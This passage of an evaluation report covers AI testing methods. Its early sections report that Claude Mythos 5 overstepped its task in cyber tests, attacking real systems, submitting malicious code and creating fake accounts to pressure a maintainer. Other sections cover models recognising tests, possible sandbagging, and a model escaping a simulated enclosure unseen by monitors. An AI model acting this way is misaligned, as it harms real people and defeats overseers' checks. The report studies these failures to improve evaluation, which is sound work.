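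| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | The company was real but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised it |

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation, which it now thinks relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

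Anthropic's best evidence comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% that way. It attributed 72% to the simulation and didn't consider whether the rest pointed to a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no evidence that the model had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

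The second set of incidents happened in the UK institute's own tests of Mythos 5 in July. The task was similar, but the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

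Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped it. They replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code, with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet. Before each replay, they added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it resumes a long task, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

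It took about four clarifications for Mythos 5 to answer more than half the time that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But its behaviour didn't change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25. An evaluator who had only asked the model about the situation would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

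In Anthropic's replays, one unambiguous line stating that the target was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. This finding may differ from the institute's because Anthropic inserted its line before the model had committed to the plan, while the institute's replays began when the attack was well under way. Another of Anthropic's results supports this explanation. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since.

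These results weaken the common defence that a model behaved badly in a test because it knew the situation wasn't real. Mythos 5 wrote that its situation was simulated when it was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Are the newer models better behaved?

In the institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was far lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero in 300 runs for Opus 5.5. But these models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

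Anthropic gives more weight to training. It found that biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a test the model hadn't trained on. Both explanations could be partly right, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations. Anthropic's experiment shows that training can reduce biased reasoning, but not how much of the drop from 60% to about 1% is due to training.

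The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did something seriously harmful about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In every one of their harmful runs, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had first written, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do on the real internet.

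The two kinds of suspicion can distort a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may be more reckless than it would be in use, so the test overstates the danger, while one that thinks someone is checking its conduct may be more careful, so the test understates it. Both kinds of suspicion can occur in a single run.

A model can also score zero because the attack looks impractical. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code either, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. It might try if the attack were easier.

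### Making tests more realistic

The obvious remedy is a test that a model can't distinguish from real use, but simulations increasingly fail to meet that standard. In 89% of runs in the institute's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main replay analysis. The figure was 24% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models.

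Evaluators can make a test more realistic by connecting it to real services, but then a misbehaving model can harm real people. Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests, argues in its statement *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet too. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These precautions are sensible, but each restriction on what a model can reach may also be a clue that it is being tested.

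Perfect realism would not solve the problem either. Mythos 5 called its test environment a simulation even when that environment was the real internet.

Evaluators can also build tests from real use. They might take a record of an agent's work for an employee, stop it where the agent met a warning, and let a new model continue from there. Because the material is real, it contains fewer of the clues that reveal an invented scenario. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes "deployment simulation" among its methods, and Hsu and Arnesen say the company is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly.

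But once the new model does something the old one didn't, the record no longer shows what would have happened next, and someone has to simulate the rest. Old records also contain few examples of rare disasters and none of situations that have never arisen. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both reality and simulation, and its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the incidents.

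### Reading the model's internal activity

If evaluators could tell directly that a model was treating a situation as a test, they could discount the result. Anthropic used two tools to look for this in its investigation of Mythos 5. One turns the model's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary language, and the other measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. The first can produce false descriptions, and the second gives only a score for each word. Anthropic treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence, but concluded only that the readings "weakly suggested" a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state.

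This evidence doesn't depend on the model's own account of itself, which is a large advantage. But it requires white-box access, which most outside evaluators don't have. Anthropic's researchers say they still trust written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because they have more experience interpreting them.

### Reading its written reasoning

Most leading models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Nearly everything known about the 2026 incidents comes partly from these records. Järviniemi and colleagues call the records crucial to understanding the incident but warn that they are hard to verify.

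They are becoming less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the UK institute's technical report of December, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

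- Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.
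- Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest simulated enclosure without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only its actions.

The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, the result shows that checking actions alone is not yet a good substitute for reading the model's reasoning.

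OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes this and argues that developers should regularly publish a few indicators of monitorability so that outsiders can follow the trend. GovAI suggests that evaluators test whether written reasoning is still a reliable sign of harmful behaviour, since pressure on the reasoning during training could make it less reliable.

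Even reasoning that is complete and easy to read can mislead. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing past runs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### Which evidence is most exposed

Good behaviour in an invented scenario is the kind of evidence most likely to mislead if a model can recognise tests, especially when the scenario is a deliberate trap and the model is new. The evaluator wants to know what the model will do when nobody is checking, but if the model recognises the trap, the test only shows how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. Clean results from automated red-teaming have the same weakness if the attacks look artificial. Using several such tests helps less than it seems to, because the model may recognise them all.

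A model may score low on a test of dangerous abilities because it is sandbagging, or deliberately failing at tasks it can do, although there is much less evidence that models do this unprompted. High scores are more reliable because recognising a test doesn't help a model solve a problem that is beyond its ability, though contamination or faulty scoring could still inflate them. Harmful behaviour in a test falls between the two, since it proves that the model can behave that way but may overstate how often it would in real use.

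Test detection is less of a problem in experiments with people than in scripted tests, because participants write their own messages and researchers measure what happens to the participants. A model might still detect the experiment if hundreds of people describe the same headache.

Observation of a model in real use is among the kinds of evidence least affected by the model's ability to recognise a test. If the model mistakes one real request in a hundred for a test, its behaviour in that request still affects a real user and belongs in the count. An auditor's evidence about the company is even less affected when it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, such as whether a pharmacist read the flagged conversations within a day.

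## Combining the kinds of evidence into one judgement

A scripted test and an audit fail for different reasons, so together they can support a conclusion that neither could support alone.

Researchers call this triangulation. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske gave the idea its classic form in 1959, when they advised researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. If a questionnaire and friends' ratings pick out the same people as anxious, both probably measure anxiety. But if the questionnaire's anxiety scores also rise and fall with its scores for an unrelated trait, such as untidiness, part of each score probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires.

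The same check works on AI judges. Suppose the pharmacy uses one model to grade its chatbot's replies for both safety and politeness, and the two grades nearly always match. The judge may be basing both grades on a pleasant tone. If so, using the same judge on a second set of questions would add little evidence, even if the two sets of results agreed closely.

### Drugs, cars and thermometers

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from fields that have tested their products for much longer, and they recommend triangulation as part of this wider comparison.

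Measures should track what happens to people. Drug developers run trials in stages before approval, and doctors and patients report side effects afterwards. An American database of such reports helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

Measures also need repeated refinement. The car industry first concentrated on drivers' mistakes. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects people in a crash, and European rules later extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists. Early thermometers gave different readings, and scientists learned more about temperature by working to make them agree. Similarly, an evaluator whose benchmark and user trial disagree should find out why before choosing one of them.

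The last lesson is that testing needs institutions. The United States passed a vehicle safety law in 1966 and set up an agency that tests cars and can have defective ones recalled. In 2015, the agency estimated that safety improvements had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, although that period began before the agency existed.

Weidinger and colleagues also explain how generative AI differs from drugs. Unlike a headache tablet, a general chatbot has no stated purpose, so it is harder to say what a test of it should measure. A user's relationship with a chatbot may also change over months. An approved tablet stays the same from year to year, but a developer may change a model within weeks. The comparison with drugs therefore works better for a pharmacy chatbot with one job than for the general model it runs on.

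Unlike drugs, some cars have been able to detect when they were being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, and more laboratory tests of the same kind would have missed them.

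### Multiplying the evidence

Likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a result is for a risky system and for an acceptable one, can put numbers on this. Suppose an evaluator puts the odds that a new model is high-risk at 1 to 4, a 20% chance. The model then passes a benchmark, an automated red-teaming test and a test with simulated customers, with likelihood ratios of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. If the results are independent, the evaluator multiplies them:

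1/4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1/40

The odds are now 1 to 40, or a chance of about 2.4%. The best of the three tests would by itself have lowered them only to 1 to 10.

Independence here means that a high-risk model that passes one test is no more likely than other high-risk models to pass the next. Suppose instead that a high-risk model has a 30% chance of recognising all three tests and behaving well in them, while a safe model always passes. In the other 70% of cases, the high-risk model passes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1. The combined ratio is

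0.30 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.37

and the odds fall only to about 1 to 11, a chance of roughly 8%.

More tests with the same weakness can't bring the ratio below 0.30, so the odds can't improve beyond about 1 to 13. The odds are now 1 to 11, and a fourth such test with a ratio of 0.5 would move them to 1 to 12. A clean result with the same ratio from a method the model can't recognise, such as a sample of real conversations, would move them to about 1 to 22. More generally, Kaur points out that if a model follows a single policy whenever it suspects a test, that policy limits how much we can learn from all the tests together.

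Nobody can measure the 30% accurately, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero. Other shared flaws can have the same effect, such as when three tests use the same judge or leave out the same group of customers. Kaur concluded that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar benchmark, come from a narrow and partly overlapping range. Clean results on both are therefore weaker evidence than two independent clean results.

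In this example, a single failure would prove the model unsafe, because a safe model never fails. In real testing, safe systems sometimes fail, and different methods often give conflicting results for the same system.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried three methods on the same applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each did at least one of three jobs: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a user's diet, or planning a trip.

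NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines three methods. Model testing checks that the application can do what its maker claims, red-teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines normal use. For model testing, NIST wrote three fixed prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, while field testers used them to find information they wanted. Both groups then filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators judged conversations from all three methods.

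NIST used the tasks as stand-ins for more serious ones, telling red-teamers that plot twists represented privileged content such as private or dangerous information. This made the exercise safe to run, but nobody has shown that an application that withholds plot twists would also protect a patient's records.

NIST (2025) published scores for three applications, one for each job. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application doesn't do its job properly.

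| Method | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each of the three applications got its worst score from a different method, so anyone who had used only one method would have missed the worst score for two of them.

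The disagreement is largest for the meal planner. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may handle single scripted prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not resemble real requests about meals.

NIST's detailed scores help to separate these explanations. In the field tests of the meal planner, the risk score was 2.03 based on users' answers and 3.56 based on annotators' judgements, so users probably missed some faults. But annotators gave the scripted conversations 6.30, so most of the gap remains when annotators judge both. The scripted conversations scored worse on four of the five questions that annotators answered for both methods. The exception was out-of-date information, which was a bigger problem in the field.

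Users were less satisfied than annotators with the television guide. They gave it the best possible score for avoiding spoilers but only middling scores for being helpful and complete. One possible reason is that it withheld too much, which NIST also counts as breaking the rules.

These explanations are tentative because the pilot was small. Greenberg and colleagues report 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 annotated sessions. In an earlier description of the programme, NIST had expected a "large number of human interactions" to show how often, and for whom, an application does good or harm, but 19 field testers are too few to show that. Annotators also had difficulty judging whether an application had broken a rule. Before NIST calibrated these answers, they couldn't decide in 111 of 741 cases.

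NIST uses the highest score from the three methods. This prevents two good results from hiding a bad one, but it means the least reliable measurement can determine the result. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from a handful of scripted prompts, and an average of the three methods would have been 4.2. Greenberg and colleagues don't yet calculate uncertainty, and they warn against using the scores to rank models.

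NIST has since drafted a more general guide, the TEVV-Athlon framework. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing evaluations around each system's risks and goals. NIST (2026) took comments on the draft until 6 October.

### Safety cases

A single score leaves out the reasoning that connects the evidence to the decision. A safety case supplies it, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long needed one. A short safety case for the pharmacy might look like this:

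- Main claim: the chatbot is safe enough to advise adults about medicines sold without a prescription.
- First supporting claim: it rarely gives ordinary customers dangerous advice. The evidence is a benchmark and a sample of real conversations.
- Second supporting claim: people who want to misuse it gain little from it. The evidence is red-teaming.
- Third supporting claim: pharmacists catch the remaining dangerous advice before it hurts anyone. The evidence is an audit, which found that they read every flagged conversation within a day.
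- Assumption: the company repeats the tests whenever it changes the model.

A critic can now look for the weak step, which here is the third supporting claim, because a customer may take an overdose within the hour. The auditor's finding is correct but doesn't support that claim. If the company had published only a list of test results, this mistake would have been much harder to see.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

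One of the eight claims is that it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned everywhere without anyone having noticed. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and an alignment assessment. Each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining four moderate arguments into a strong one is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that hides its misalignment during tests could undermine at least two of them, the alignment assessment and the argument from earlier models, because experience with earlier models also relies partly on tests. Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

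Governments have taken up the idea more loosely. The UK AI Security Institute has published research on how developers could write safety cases. The European Union's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to explain in writing why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she wants them to look for ways it could be unsafe. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible for it had widely assumed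 the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Kaur suggests a numerical check on safety cases. If evaluators could calculate the most confidence that each piece of evidence can support, they could reject as unsound any safety case that claims more confidence than all the pieces together allow. Kaur isn't confident that this would work in practice, because real safety cases mix measurements with arguments that have no numbers.

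### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biology

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a new model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with beneficial projects in those fields can apply for Mythos, whose safeguards are looser. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed the higher of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

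A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic had judged, "with some uncertainty", that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, reached only CB-1. In September it decided the same about Claude Opus 5.5, partly because that model still had several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

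For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams to use the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
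- No report on the test so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz agrees.

The decision looks reasonable, but these results are weaker evidence than they appear. Graders estimated the time saved, and participants gave their opinions about what they could have done. The software developers in METR's study believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The low feasibility scores may also understate what the model can do, because the teams reported significant operational problems that may have come from the tools around it.

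The estimated saving rose by nearly 80%, but the best feasibility score stayed at 3 or below. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's poor judgement, which makes sense if judgement is what a rare expert contributes. But Mowshowitz wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and without that number outsiders can't tell how close the model came. Anthropic both sets the threshold, which it had revised earlier in the year, and decides whether a model meets it.

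Mowshowitz's larger doubt is whether this method would reveal a sudden advance before it happens. Each new model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic can reasonably conclude that the change is small. But he expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures. That person might be a user who has had the model for three months and finds a trick that a team with 16 hours to complete a task wouldn't. Repeating the exercise some months after release, with the best methods users have found by then, would partly address this.

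The definition of CB-2 also suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could compare teams that have the model but no specialist with teams that have a specialist but no model. The trial would be small because few such specialists exist, but it would test whether the model can replace a specialist.

### A plan for the pharmacy chatbot

Most systems pose less extreme risks, and their operators can plan what evidence to gather. Suppose the pharmacy wants its chatbot to give adults health information and advise them on common medicines. It could commit to the following plan before anyone sees a result.

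| Question | Method | Sample | Evaluator | Result that stops release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it get doses right? | Benchmark of new, secret questions | 3,000 questions | A university's pharmacy department | Any dangerous dose |
| Can someone misuse it? | Red-teaming | 8 two-day campaigns by different pairs of testers | An outside security company | Help with forging a prescription in 2 or more campaigns |
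| Do customers choose better? | Randomised trial | 800 adults | Medical researchers | The 95% interval includes a drop of 5 points or more in safe choices |
| What happens in normal use? | Release to 1% of customers for a month | 2,000 conversations, drawn at random | Hospital pharmacists | Harmful advice in 5 or more |
| Do staff check flagged conversations? | Audit during that month | 100 flagged conversations | An auditor chosen by the insurer | Any that no pharmacist read within a day |

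The first three steps happen before any customer uses the chatbot. The other two happen during a limited release, and a bad result in either would end the release.

If a chatbot gave no dangerous doses in 3,000 independent questions, the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous doses would be about one in 1,000. Requiring zero dangerous doses is strict, because a chatbot that gave one in every 10,000 questions on average would fail about a quarter of the time.

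The rule for red-teaming allows one successful attack, because determined attackers eventually break nearly every model. The testers would also attack a copy with planted faults and an older version with a good record, without knowing which was which, to measure how well they can tell unsafe systems from safe ones.

The rule for the trial discourages small samples. With 400 people in each group, the interval extends about 7 percentage points each way, so a chatbot that raised safe choices from 50% to 60% would almost certainly pass. In a trial with 100 people in total, the same chatbot would fail about two times in three. If a company only had to avoid a statistically significant bad result, it would have an incentive to run a tiny trial, which would rarely produce one.

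In the limited release, a chatbot that gave harmful advice in 0.1% of conversations would trigger the rule about 5% of the time, and one that did so in 0.5% would trigger it 97% of the time.

Strict rules can reject an acceptable chatbot. If such a chatbot had a 10% chance of failing each of the five checks by bad luck, it would fail at least one 41% of the time. The company would be tempted to repeat a failed check until the chatbot passed, so it should publish every attempt and use new questions each time. In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues described a similar precaution at Google DeepMind. Developers used some evaluations to improve a model, while release decisions relied on others whose prompts the development team couldn't see.

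The five checks also share some weaknesses. Pharmacists judge both the benchmark and the sampled conversations, so if their definition of harmful advice leaves out useless remedies, neither check will catch such advice. The trial covers only adults and the medical problems the researchers chose. None of the checks would reveal a harm that affects one customer in a million, or show whether people have stopped seeing a doctor. The pharmacy would need to keep monitoring after a full release, and to repeat at least the benchmark after every change to the model.

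### More evidence or more reassurance

A sceptic might say that a plan like this gives the pharmacy five things to advertise instead of one. Feffer and colleagues worried that red-teaming could become security theater, and a company could also run a benchmark, a trial and an audit for show. Readers may well find a longer report more convincing, even if its evidence is no stronger.

Passed tests are weaker evidence of safety when a company can choose which results to publish. Suppose an unsafe system has a 50% chance of passing any one test and a safe system always passes. If the company names three independent tests in advance and the system passes them all, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.125, which is fairly strong evidence of safety. If the company quietly runs six such tests and publishes only three passes, readers see the same results, but the ratio is 0.66 because an unsafe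 system has about a 66% chance of passing at least three of the six.

Deciding beforehand which tests to run and which results would stop a release removes much of this problem, but it doesn't help if the company chose easy tests. That is a reason to let outsiders choose some of the tests, and to ask whether the evaluations have ever changed a decision. None of the six early red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had stopped a release.

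Anthropic's August report gives some support to each side. It disclosed that the company's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict. The February report had therefore given readers more reassurance than the facts justified. But the company corrected the verdict in public, and red-teaming the public product would not have uncovered the gap, because the filters were on there.
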